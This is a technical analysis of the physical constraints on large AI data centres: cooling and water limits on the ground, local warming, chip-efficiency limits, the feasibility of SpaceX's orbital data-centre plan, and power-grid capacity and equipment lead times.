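A campus with 5 GW of IT power might be in a place where the air reaches 45 °C on the hottest afternoon. On a milder summer day, dry coolers can remove most of the campus's heat. Exhaust air measured at data centres in Phoenix was 8–14 °C warmer than the surrounding air. If the air warms by 10 °C, removing 5 GW takes about 440,000 cubic metres of air per second. For air moving at 3 metres per second, the coolers need openings with a total area of 0.15 square kilometres. With gaps to keep the coolers from drawing in each other's exhaust, they might occupy half a square kilometre. The fans would use about 75 MW, or 1.5% of the IT power.

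Another estimate, for a 9 GW campus called Stratos, is larger but of a similar order. The campus is planned in Utah with its own gas-fired power plant. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, calculated that it might need about 400 acres (1.6 square kilometres) of fans to cool hot water from that plant, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘So much worse than I even thought’* (2026). Developers of large rural campuses have room for coolers. At Stratos, the first part of the site alone covers 10,000 acres, and the fans would take up 4% of it.

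On the 45 °C afternoon, the coolant temperature makes a large difference. If the chips need water at 30 °C, it returns from them at about 40 °C. That is colder than the outdoor air, so the dry coolers can't remove any of the heat and chillers have to move all 5 GW. If the chillers release that heat at 60 °C and use twice the Carnot minimum, they need about 1 GW of electricity.

If the chips accept 45 °C water, it returns at 55 °C. Dry coolers can cool it to 50 °C, which removes half of the heat in the water, and chillers remove the rest. With four-fifths of the site's heat in the water, the chillers move 2 GW of heat across a small temperature gap, which takes about 0.2 GW of power. Cooling the air around the servers takes about another 0.2 GW. Using warm water therefore cuts the extra demand from 1 GW to 0.4 GW.

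The table shows these results alongside two ways of using water. The water figures include drainage but not the extra evaporation that very hot air causes.

| Method on the 45 °C day | Extra power for chillers | Water that day |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers only, 30 °C coolant | 1.0 GW | Almost none |
| Dry coolers and chillers, 45 °C coolant | 0.4 GW | Almost none |
| Evaporation for all the heat, all day | None | 200 million litres |
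| Evaporation for half the heat, ten hours | None | 42 million litres |

The chiller figures may be optimistic. If the Louisiana sites have a PUE of 1.1 with evaporation, a saving of 25–35% implies a PUE of 1.5–1.7 for dry versions at the summer peak. That would add 2–3 GW on a 5 GW campus, so a developer who chose an inefficient dry design would need a much larger power supply than the table suggests.

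The 200 million litres is about 5% of what New York City uses on an average day, and few places could spare that much. In 2006, the latest year with national data, American water systems serving more than half a million people averaged 36 million litres a day of unused treatment capacity, about enough to remove 1 GW of heat by evaporation. Smaller systems had much less.

Some projects have already met this limit. When a data centre asked Newton County, Georgia, for 23 million litres a day, a water authority representative replied, "we just don't have the water". Han and colleagues also describe a data centre in Indiana that may be unable to run at full capacity until its allocation of 30 million litres a day arrives in 2031, even though its servers use a closed loop. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026) report in *From Grid to Chip* that a utility authority in Michigan suspended water supply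 to a data centre for twelve months.

Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026) reports that the developer of Stratos halved its plan after protests in which water was residents' main concern. Many residents paid to object to a transfer of 1,900 acre-feet of water from a ranch. If that is a yearly amount, as water rights usually are, it comes to 6.4 million litres a day, about 2% of what would be needed to remove 9 GW of heat by evaporation. In that case, the developer could not have meant to cool the campus mainly with that water. Opposition to the transfer still contributed to a much larger cut than physical limits on cooling would have required.

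### Warming around the site

Whatever the cooling method, the heat ends up in the local air or water. Between June and October 2025, researchers at Arizona State University drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four data centres of 36 to 169 MW near Phoenix. Air downwind was on average 0.7–0.9 °C warmer than air upwind, and at most 2.2 °C warmer (*Turning down the heat from data centers*, 2026). The researchers detected the effect up to about 500 metres from the sites' edges. Because they measured both sides of each site at the same time, a generally hot day cannot explain the difference.

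Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used satellite data to compare land-surface temperatures before and after thousands of data centres opened outside dense urban areas. They found an average rise of 2 °C, and a rise of 1 °C 4.5 km away, which they attributed to the data centres' heat. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, replies that most of these sites were only around 10–20 MW, that operators power them up gradually, and that sunlight absorbed by concrete roofs and car parks could explain the warming.

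Arithmetic supports Judge. Spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 km, 20 MW of heat comes to 0.3 watts per square metre, while sunlight averages roughly 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A source that weak could not warm the whole circle by 1 °C. Roofs and paving better explain the warming close to the buildings, and other development nearby may explain some of the warming farther out. The Phoenix measurements are better evidence on waste heat, though they cover only four sites in one climate.

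Gigawatt campuses could release enough heat to warm their surroundings, especially if they generate their own power on site. Davies expects Stratos's power plant to add 7–8 GW of waste heat to the 9 GW from the computers, for a total of about 16 GW in one valley. He estimates that this would warm the valley by 5 °F (2.8 °C) during the day and by up to 28 °F (15.6 °C) at night.

Davies calls these back-of-the-envelope figures. A rough estimate of the warming is the heat released divided by the heat capacity of the air that passes over the site each second. If a wind of 2 metres per second carries the heat away in a layer 10 km wide and 50 metres deep, 16 GW warms that layer by about 15 °C. If the air mixes to a height of 1 km and the wind blows at 3 metres per second, the warming is about 0.5 °C. The night figure is possible if cold, still air traps the heat near the ground, but hot exhaust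 rises and might break through that air. The day figure looks high. A proper answer would need a weather model of the valley. Whatever the weather, halving the plan would roughly halve the warming.

Warming on that scale would be a serious reason for a county to refuse a permit. The chips would still work, but the operator would have to size the coolers for the warmer air that the campus produced.

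### The least heat that computing can produce

Physics also limits how much computing each watt can do. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure turns two possible states into one, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2, and the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy. At room temperature, the minimum heat per bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

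An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation on 16-bit numbers, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's minimum. The number of bits an operation has to erase depends on the circuit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a very lean 4-bit multiplier would switch about 30 transistors per operation. That number grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, which implies about 480 for 16-bit numbers. If each transistor erases one bit when it switches, the H100 uses about 500,000 times the minimum.

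CMOS, the technology used in today's chips, cannot close most of that gap. Ho and colleagues estimate that a transistor needs 10–100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably. Chips also lose energy whenever they charge the wires between transistors, and that loss depends on wire length and the square of the voltage. The researchers sampled thousands of random combinations of these quantities from plausible ranges. Their central estimate of the efficiency limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for precision.

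That figure is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The voltage range alone, 0.1–0.6 volts, changes the energy lost in wires by a factor of 36. Some of the assumptions are generous. The shortest wires in the model would require transistors 2.5 nanometres apart, while in an industry roadmap the spacing shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. The estimate leaves out analogue chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible computing, which in principle avoids Landauer's limit by not erasing information.

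If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, it would reach the central limit in about 2038. At 26% a year, it would take until about 2045. Plans for the next few years fall well before either date.

These limits can rule out a plan that promises too much computing from too little power, but not one that specifies only gigawatts, because inefficient chips can use any amount of power. Suppose a company promised 10 billion H100 equivalents from a 1 GW site. Each would get 0.1 watts, so the chips would have to be 7,000 times as efficient as the H100 even if nothing else on the site used electricity. CMOS chips almost certainly cannot be that efficient. Landauer's limit would still allow it, so the promise would depend on inventing another kind of computer.

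### Heating the planet

One terawatt (1,000 GW) of heat from data centres would average 0.002 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface, which covers about 510 trillion square metres. Human greenhouse-gas emissions now trap roughly 3 watts per square metre, about 1,500 times as much. SpaceX's 20 GW target for 2027 would add 0.00004 watts per square metre, and generating the electricity from gas might double that.

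If AI capacity kept growing exponentially, its heat could eventually matter on a planetary scale. Producing 1 watt per square metre of the Earth's surface would take 510 terawatts, about 25 times all the energy people now use. AI capacity was roughly 30 GW at the end of 2025, and doubling every year would bring it to 510 terawatts in about 14 years. No company has announced anything close to that, and supplies of electricity and chips would slow the growth long before then.

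### Which plans heat can stop

Neither planetary heating nor Landauer's limit rules out any announced ground-based plan. The practical limit of CMOS chips matters only for plans that promise a certain amount of computing. The wet-bulb temperature and the Carnot limit constrain particular designs. For example, a cooling tower in a humid city cannot supply 30 °C water on the worst days, but the developer can add chillers or buy chips that accept warmer water.

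Chillers can remove the heat, but they draw on the same electricity supply as the computers. If a campus has a fixed 5 GW connection and cooling on the hottest day uses 20% as much power as the computers, the computers can draw at most about 4.2 GW that afternoon. A plan based on the full 5 GW would overstate the computing available then by a fifth.

A shortage of water can rule out a site even when the developer can afford to expand the supply. Han and colleagues describe a project to expand water supply and treatment in Indiana that will cost more than $1 billion and take about six years. At Nvidia's figure of $50–60 billion per gigawatt, a 5 GW campus costs $250–300 billion, so a developer could pay for the whole expansion with less than half a percent of its budget, but it would still have to wait the six years. A company with a deadline in 2027 or 2028 would have to find a site with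 spare water, or use dry coolers and find the electricity to run chillers on the hottest days.

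## Heat, sunlight and launch mass for data centres in orbit

A satellite has no air or water to carry its heat away, so it can only radiate the heat into space as infrared light. Critics of orbital data centres therefore often appeal to thermodynamics. SpaceX has the largest plan for such data centres. In the filing for its stock-market listing in May 2026, it described launching 100 GW of AI computing each year, with deployment beginning in 2028, according to the news site SpaceWar. It gave no date for reaching the full rate.

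When SpaceX first applied for permission in January 2026, SpaceWar objected that the application contained no satellite design, cooling system, launch rate or cost estimate. Some of those details have since appeared. In June SpaceX showed AI1, a satellite of about 150 kW, described in Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). In November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorised up to a million data-centre satellites, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

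*One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) describes SpaceX's planned data-centre satellites. Each carries computers that draw 175 kW on average and 250 kW at peak, and sheds the heat through fold-out radiators filled with liquid. SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033, a tenth of them by 2035, half by 2038 and all of them by 2040. It hopes to start in 2027 or 2028. On 1 December Nvidia announced a computer for these satellites with 72 of its Rubin chips. If each chip draws 2,500 watts, as Nvidia's ground-based designs imply, the computer would draw about 180 kW, so each satellite could carry one.

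The licence is weak evidence that the plan will work, because the FCC said commercial viability was outside its remit. It is also too small for SpaceX's goal of launching 100 GW a year. A million satellites of 175 kW come to 175 GW, which SpaceX would reach in 21 months at that rate. If each satellite lasts five years, keeping a million in orbit takes 200,000 replacements a year, or 35 GW. To keep launching 100 GW a year, SpaceX would need a larger licence or satellites of about 500 kW.

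### How large the radiators have to be

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates:

heat per square metre = εσT⁴

Here T is the surface's temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature. At 330 K (57 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each face of a flat panel radiates about 605 watts per square metre. With both faces radiating, the panel emits about 1.2 kW per square metre, so 1 GW of heat needs about 0.83 square kilometres of panel.

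A real radiator removes less heat, because other parts of the satellite block some of its view of space and because it absorbs infrared light from the Earth and some sunlight. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes that blocked views reduce the radiated heat by 15% and that each square metre of surface absorbs 150 watts. The table applies those losses to both faces.

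| Radiator temperature | Ideal panel area for 1 GW of heat | Area with Turyshev's losses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 1.2 km² | 2.5 km² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 0.8 km² | 1.4 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 0.65 km² | 1.0 km² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 0.4 km² | 0.5 km² |

The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller. The chips limit how hot it can get. With coolant at 57 °C, the 1,000-watt chip from the ground-based example would reach about 87 °C, which is around the limit for an older Nvidia chip. Running at the 350 K (77 °C) that Turyshev uses would require chips that tolerate more heat or better cooling plates.

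A heat pump could shrink the radiators by making them hotter than the chips, but the extra solar panels needed to power it would take up more area than it saved. Pumping heat from 330 K to 400 K with twice the Carnot minimum work takes 42% more electricity. For each gigawatt, the radiators would shrink by about 0.3 square kilometres, while the solar panels would have to grow by more than 1.2 square kilometres.

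### Sunlight and the size of a satellite

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Solar panels that convert a quarter of it produce about 340 watts per square metre, so generating 1 GW takes 2.9 square kilometres of panels. SpaceX can keep them in nearly constant sunlight by using a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between the Earth's day and night sides.

Turyshev's worked example is more cautious. It adds 25% to the computers' power for the satellite's other equipment and allows for conversion losses and ageing panels, which raises the solar area to 5.6 square kilometres per gigawatt of IT power. The radiators need 2.5 square kilometres of surface, or 1.25 square kilometres of radiator panel if both faces radiate. On either calculation, the solar panels are several times as large as the radiators, so a critic who accepts that SpaceX can put the solar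 panels in orbit has no good reason to call the radiators impossibly large.

The same conclusion follows without designing a radiator. If a thin, flat panel faces the Sun and absorbs and emits light equally well, it takes in 1,361 watts per square metre on one face and radiates from both. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, it settles at 331 K, or 58 °C. If solar cells turn a quarter of the absorbed energy into electricity and chips on the back turn that electricity into heat, the panel must still radiate the same total heat, so its average temperature stays the same. Heat from the Earth would warm it somewhat.

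*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16 MW satellite made of panels measuring one to four square metres each, with chips and radiators spread over the same area as the solar cells. Nearly every component would need a custom design, so the proposal is better evidence of what is physically possible than of what SpaceX will launch in 2028.

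According to the calculations, a conventional 175 kW satellite would need 145–240 square metres of radiator at 330 K and about 510 square metres of solar panel. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the satellites' length as 70–75 metres. If the radiator and solar panels ran the full length, the radiator would be 2–3.5 metres wide and the panels a little over 7 metres wide. At the 250 kW peak, the satellite would need up to 340 square metres of radiator, unless the operator let the radiator run hotter for a while.

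### How much mass SpaceX would have to launch

SpaceX calculates that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per tonne, would add 100 GW of computing a year, Space Connect reports. SpaceX would launch them on Starship, a fully reusable rocket that was still in flight testing in May 2026. It expects Starship to carry about 200 tonnes per flight and eventually to fly as often as once an hour. At that payload, a million tonnes would take 5,000 flights a year, or about 14 a day. If Starship carried only 100 tonnes, SpaceX would need 10,000 flights a year, which is more than one an hour.

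SpaceX's figure of 100 kW per tonne, or 10 kg per kilowatt, is the most doubtful part of this calculation. Turyshev estimates 34–59 kg per kilowatt of IT power. Solar arrays account for about 17 kg and radiators for 12.5 kg. The remaining 5–30 kg covers the structure, propulsion, communications equipment and the housing for the chips. Turyshev assumes solar arrays that produce 100 watts per kilogram, while the best in a survey of existing spacecraft produce 165. Even those would weigh about 10 kg per kilowatt of computing, leaving nothing in SpaceX's allowance for radiators or computers.

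SpaceX's existing satellites suggest that Turyshev's range may be too high for a company that mass-produces satellites. In a Google study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues estimate that a recent Starlink internet satellite weighs 575 kg and generates about 28 kW. That is 21 kg per kilowatt for the whole satellite, although it carries no AI computers or radiators for them. A small radiator described in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) would shed 2 kW and weigh about 5 kg. Adding radiators that light to the Starlink satellite would bring it to about 23 kg per kilowatt, still more than twice SpaceX's assumption. The radiators may need to be heavier, since tiny meteoroids can puncture them, and Turyshev expects large ones to need separate sections and valves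 to isolate leaks.

| Mass per kilowatt | Basis | Mass for 100 GW | Flights of 200 tonnes | Flights of 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | SpaceX's assumption | 1.0 million tonnes | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 23 kg | Starlink satellite plus light radiators | 2.3 million tonnes | 11,500 | 23,000 |
| 34 kg | Turyshev's low estimate | 3.4 million tonnes | 17,000 | 34,000 |
| 59 kg | Turyshev's high estimate | 5.9 million tonnes | 29,500 | 59,000 |

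SpaceX now launches far less than any of these masses. According to its listing documents, as reported by Fortune (2026), it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. The documents also give a figure of about 7,400 tonnes. If that is the total from the start of 2023 to March 2026, SpaceX has averaged about 2,300 tonnes a year. The plan would need more than 400 times as much each year on SpaceX's own assumption about mass, and 1,500 to 2,600 times as much on Turyshev's. At its present rate, SpaceX could launch 0.04–0.23 GW of orbital computing a year if it launched nothing else.

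Satellite production would have to grow as much as launch capacity. Adding 100 GW a year would take about 570,000 satellites a year at 175 kW each. SpaceX was operating about 9,600 Starlink satellites in March 2026, and it would have to build that many AI satellites every six days. It would also need enough chips for them, and it hopes to make some of these in its proposed Terafab factory.

The energy rockets use doesn't rule out data centres in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate Starship's fuel cost at about $8 per kilogram of payload. At their prices for methane and liquid oxygen, $8 buys roughly 26 kg of propellant. About 5.6 kg of that is methane, which contains 280 megajoules. A satellite that produces 100 watts per kilogram would generate that much energy for each kilogram of its mass in about a month. At 25 watts per kilogram, it would take a little over four months of a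 five-year life.

### What the cost studies compare

The Google study was early research for Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for clusters of satellites that carry its own AI chips. Google and the satellite company Planet Labs intend to launch two test satellites by early 2027, according to The Next Web. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a learning curve to estimate future launch prices. SpaceX's price per kilogram had fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled. When the Falcon Heavy rocket appeared, the price was about $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes. Launching another 370,000 tonnes would double that total almost ten times, and ten 20% reductions would bring the price to about $190 per kilogram (1,800 × 0.8¹⁰). The researchers conclude that the price could fall to $200 per kilogram or less by about 2035 if SpaceX averaged around 180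 Starship flights a year.

The study acknowledges that this forecast is sensitive to where the curve starts. The 7,400 tonnes launched since 2023 amount to more than four doublings, which should already have brought the price down to about $700 per kilogram. Yet Turyshev's comparison implies a current public price of about $3,400 for Falcon 9. Part of the difference may be profit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates of SpaceX's margin as high as 75%, which would put its cost of launching its own satellites on Falcon 9 at around $900. They also estimate Starship's cost from its design, at about $460 if SpaceX never reused a part and $60 or less if it used each part ten times.

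At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like Starlink's would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life. That is comparable to the $570–3,000 per kilowatt that electricity costs American data centres each year, but it excludes the cost of building the satellite.

Turyshev includes the cost of building the satellite as well as launching it. Excluding chips, a data centre on the ground costs $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt for buildings, power equipment and cooling. At 40 kg per kilowatt, an orbital data centre matches that only if building and launching the satellite together cost $250–1,000 per kilogram. If launch cost $200 per kilogram, SpaceX would have $50–800 per kilogram left to build the satellite. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats the $250–1,000 threshold and puts published launch prices at roughly ten times that level.

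This threshold depends heavily on mass. At SpaceX's 10 kg per kilowatt, it would be $1,000–4,000 per kilogram, and the top of that range exceeds the Falcon 9 price. The comparison also leaves out five years of electricity for the site on the ground, which would add roughly $3,000–15,000 per kilowatt to its cost. But a building on the ground can outlast several generations of chips, while a satellite's power and cooling equipment burns up with its computers.

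Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that 1,000 GPUs in orbit could require more than 16 tonnes of hardware. Launching it would cost about $74,000 per GPU at current Falcon 9 prices, and about $1,600 at SpaceX's long-term target price for Starship.

In January 2026 Musk said that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within "two to three years, three at the latest", that is, by January 2029. In its study, Google does not expect launch costs to become comparable with electricity costs until the mid-2030s. SpaceX is better placed than Google to know its own costs, but it has not published figures to support the earlier date.

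### Radiation, repair and networking

Sceptics also doubt that ordinary AI chips can survive in space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested this by putting one of Google's Trillium chips and its server in a proton beam. They expect chips shielded by the equivalent of a centimetre of aluminium to receive about 150 rad of radiation a year in a low dawn–dusk orbit, or 750 rad over five years. In the test, the chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, but the accumulated dose caused no permanent failures even at 15,000 rad, the highest they tried.

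Radiation exposure depends on altitude. At 1,600 km, the tethered design would receive about 1,000 rad a year behind a shield of water and aluminium. At that rate, a chip would take only two years to reach 2,000 rad, the dose at which Google saw memory problems. SpaceX originally asked for orbits up to 2,000 km, but the FCC limited its satellites to 1,002 km.

Errors are a more serious problem than permanent damage. In the tests, radiation corrupted a calculation without triggering any warning about once per 17 rad, which would mean about nine silent errors a year for each chip in orbit. A chip that answers one query a second would spoil about one answer in three million, which users would hardly notice. A training run that used 100,000 such chips would suffer about 100 silent errors an hour, and because the chips work in step, one error can spread through the whole model. Software can catch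 some of these errors, but the Google team says the effect of such errors on training needs more study.

Technicians can replace a failed chip within hours on the ground, but in orbit the simplest solution is to launch spares, which adds mass. Turyshev calculates that if 10% of satellites failed each year, computing would cost 27% more over a five-year mission than if none did, and 58% more if 20% failed. If the efficiency of the best chips on the ground also improved by 20% a year, the penalty at the 10% failure rate would rise from 27% to 93%. Chips on the ground also become outdated, but their owner can replace them without rebuilding the power supply.

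Networking limits what the satellites can do. One gigawatt of computing would be spread over about 5,700 satellites. Links between satellites now carry 1–100 gigabits per second, while Google estimates that large-scale training needs around 10,000. Google proposes flying the satellites much closer together than in any existing constellation, with 81 inside a circle of 1 km radius. A laboratory test reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short distance. SpaceX would need less bandwidth between its satellites if they mainly answered users' queries, since a single 72-chip computer can run a large model. The radiation results also favour using the satellites to answer queries.

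### Verdicts by date

Thermodynamics does not rule out SpaceX's plan at any date. Each gigawatt of data-centre power in orbit needs roughly 1 to 2.5 square kilometres of radiators, depending on their temperature and losses, and a larger area of solar panels. Spreading these across a million satellites would keep the radiators and panels on each one to a manageable size.

The world's launch capacity is too small to put 100 GW of data centres a year into orbit in 2028. If SpaceX doubled its present annual launch mass in 2027, doubled it again in 2028 and used all of it for data centres, it would launch about 9,200 tonnes in 2028. That is enough for 0.9 GW at 10 kg per kilowatt, or 0.2–0.3 GW on Turyshev's estimates. No other launch company could make up the difference. Forecasts of AI computing before 2029 can safely leave out anything close to 100 GW in orbit, although a few test satellites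 or even a few hundred megawatts remain possible.

Musk predicts a few hundred gigawatts a year in about five years, which would be 2031. Even 100 GW by then would require launch mass to more than triple every year for five years, if satellites are as light as SpaceX assumes. If they weigh 40 kg per kilowatt, launch mass would have to more than quadruple every year. Launches of a new rocket could grow that fast at first, but keeping up the pace until there are 14 or more flights a day would also require launch sites, fuel plants and satellite factories on a scale that nobody has built. The odds of this happening are probably below 1%.

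The goal of launching 100 GW a year is unlikely to be met by the mid-2030s, but it is no longer out of reach by then. If launch mass doubled every year, SpaceX would reach a million tonnes a year in about 2035. At the same growth rate, with satellites weighing 34–59 kg per kilowatt, it would not reach 100 GW a year until 2037 or 2038.

SpaceX should easily meet the 2033 deadline for its first satellite. At 175 kW, it would weigh at most about 10 tonnes on Turyshev's estimates, which Falcon 9 can lift. The deadline for a tenth of the constellation, 17.5 GW by November 2035, is a better test. At 10 kg per kilowatt, that would take 875 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each, or about five years at the 180 flights a year in Google's study. At Turyshev's 34–59 kg per kilowatt, it would take 17 to 29 years. SpaceX could therefore meet that deadline only by building much lighter satellites than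 Turyshev expects, or by flying Starship far more often than Google assumed.

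## Whether the electricity can be supplied in time

A ground-based data centre that needs 1 GW in 2028 can draw on existing power plants, wait for new ones or build its own. To use the grid, it needs spare supply in the region and a connection by its opening date. If it can't get both, it has to generate power on site or persuade the utility to connect it on condition that it uses less power when supply is tight.

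### Spare capacity on the grid

Planners work out a region's spare capacity, or headroom, by subtraction:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

*Accredited capacity* is the part of a power source's nameplate capacity that planners count on when supply is tightest. Reserves cover breakdowns and demand above the forecast.

PJM, which runs the grid for more than 67 million people between Chicago and New Jersey, buys capacity at auction before each year begins. In December 2025 it bought capacity for the year starting in June 2027. The table breaks down the result, using figures and ratios from PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025).

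| GW | Nameplate | Accredited |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand plus a 20% reserve | 197.5 | 152.4 |
| Capacity PJM obtained | 189.0 | 145.8 |
| Headroom | −8.5 | −6.6 |

The forecast peak was about 165 GW, and a 20% reserve raised the requirement to 197.5 GW of nameplate capacity. PJM credited the average plant with 77% of its nameplate, so the 197.5 GW counted as 152.4 GW. Customers who had agreed to use less when prices rose covered 0.1 GW of the gap, leaving a shortfall of about 6.5 GW.

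The accredited requirement is lower than peak demand because it already includes the 77% discount. Comparing the 145.8 GW of accredited supply directly with the 165 GW peak would give a shortfall of 19 GW before adding any reserve, about three times the true shortfall.

Negative headroom means that PJM would have a smaller reserve than it aims for, which makes a shortage more likely but not certain. PJM sets its reserve target so that it expects a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. After a similar result in the following auction, PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) said that the grid would have slimmer reserves but might still serve everyone reliably.

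The planner's forecast may already include the data centre in question. PJM's forecast of peak demand had risen by 5.2 GW since the previous auction, largely because of data centres and other large users. If a 1 GW campus is in that forecast, it already contributes to the 6.5 GW shortfall, and subtracting it again would double-count it. If half of the added demand arrived late, the shortfall would shrink by about 2.4 GW.

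PJM's capacity auction for the year starting in June 2028 fell 6.8 GW short. PJM obtained 3.4 GW more accredited capacity than the year before, but only 0.5 GW came from new plants and upgrades. Most of the rest came from giving existing plants more credit and from owners offering more of their capacity. PJM held the auction 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more, which left too little time to build a gas plant in response.

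### Why solar panels and batteries count for less

To accredit a power source, planners simulate the grid hour by hour through many combinations of weather and breakdowns. They then estimate how much adding a little more of that source would reduce shortages, compared with adding a perfectly reliable plant. The next table shows the results from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*.

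| Source | Accredited share of nameplate | Nameplate GW for 1 accredited GW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 1.0 |
| Gas turbine with oil as a second fuel | 76% | 1.3 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 75% | 1.3 |
| Gas turbine without a second fuel | 59% | 1.7 |
| Four-hour batteries | 57% | 1.8 |
| Onshore wind | 37% | 2.7 |
| Solar panels that follow the Sun | 7% | 14 |

Solar panels in a region all produce power at about the same time. The first ones help on hot afternoons, but once a region has many, shortages become most likely when the Sun is low or down, and another panel does little to prevent them. Each additional four-hour battery also helps less, because the batteries already installed can cover the shorter shortages and those that remain last longer than four hours. PJM therefore credits ten-hour storage with 76% of its rated capacity.

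*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) goes further and says that another four-hour battery now adds little on most American grids. How much it adds depends heavily on the region, as PJM's 57% shows.

These ratings measure a source's reliability rather than how much energy it produces. Fourteen gigawatts of solar panels in a sunny place would produce about 3.5 GW on average over a year, but PJM would count them as 1 GW of reliable capacity. A company can therefore buy enough solar power to match its yearly consumption and still leave the grid short of power on a winter evening.

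PJM discounts gas plants too. It counts 76% of the capacity of a gas turbine that can also burn oil, but 59% for one that can't, which suggests that interruptions to the gas supply explain much of the discount. The rating for the gas-only turbine was 67% a year earlier, according to PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2028/2029 Base Residual Auction*. Accredited supply can therefore fall even if no plants close.

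### How long new plants and connections take

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis track 40,000 American generators and use satellite images to check construction. They expect less than 10 GW of new gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, because too few plants are far enough along. Solar and batteries should each add more than 20 GW a year. But after accreditation, which counts only the capacity that can be relied on when supply is tight, all sources together add only about 15 GW a year, rising above 20 GW by the end of the decade. They forecast 21 GW of new data centres in 2026 alone, and conclude that the country has almost no spare capacity now and will have a shortfall by 2027.

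New gas plants cannot close the gap quickly because their equipment has long *lead times*, the waits between order and delivery. In June 2026 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the lead time for gas turbines at three to four years, up from about 18 months historically. According to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), manufacturers' first free slots by September were after 2030. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) cites lead times of five to seven years. SemiAnalysis's September figure is probably the best guide to when the earliest turbine would arrive, because the firm tracks manufacturers' orders each quarter. The longer waits may apply to particular models.

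| Item | Wait | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| New gas turbine | 4 years or more | Gas plants, for the grid or for one campus |
| Transformer for a power plant | 3–4 years | Sending a large new plant's power to the grid |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 4–6 years from planning to operation | New firm supply for the region |
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years, depending on the state | The campus, even where supply is ample |

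The figures for grid connections are the least certain. Newkirk and colleagues based them on the median time that power plants spent in each region's *interconnection queue*, the list of projects waiting for permission to connect. They acknowledge that the queue for large users may move at a different speed. Utilities also postpone connections they have promised. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that offer a developer 500 MW in 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty, because transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers will not arrive sooner.

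A signed grid connection agreement doesn't guarantee that a power plant will be built. Since 2020, developers in the PJM grid region have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that had such agreements, more than half of it gas. The main reasons were denied permits, late equipment and failed financing.

For a campus due at the end of 2028, these waits rule out a power plant that nobody has yet ordered equipment for. The developer can still use the grid if a utility has already committed capacity to the campus, or if a plant that will open in time has power to sell.

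Some developers instead put the campus beside an existing plant. Amazon has arranged to take 1.2 GW at a site next to the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, reaching the full amount by 2032. This avoids the wait for new generators but leaves less electricity for other customers. Texas regulators therefore required in two such deals that, when the grid operator asks, the data centre cut its use or switch to backup power and the plant return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

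### Generating power on site

*Behind-the-meter power* is electricity generated on the data centre's side of its grid meter, or with no grid connection. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for an isolated campus typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, roughly a tenth of the $50–60 billion that Nvidia estimates for the whole campus. Developers have usually asked for on-site power to start in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections are often delayed towards 2030.

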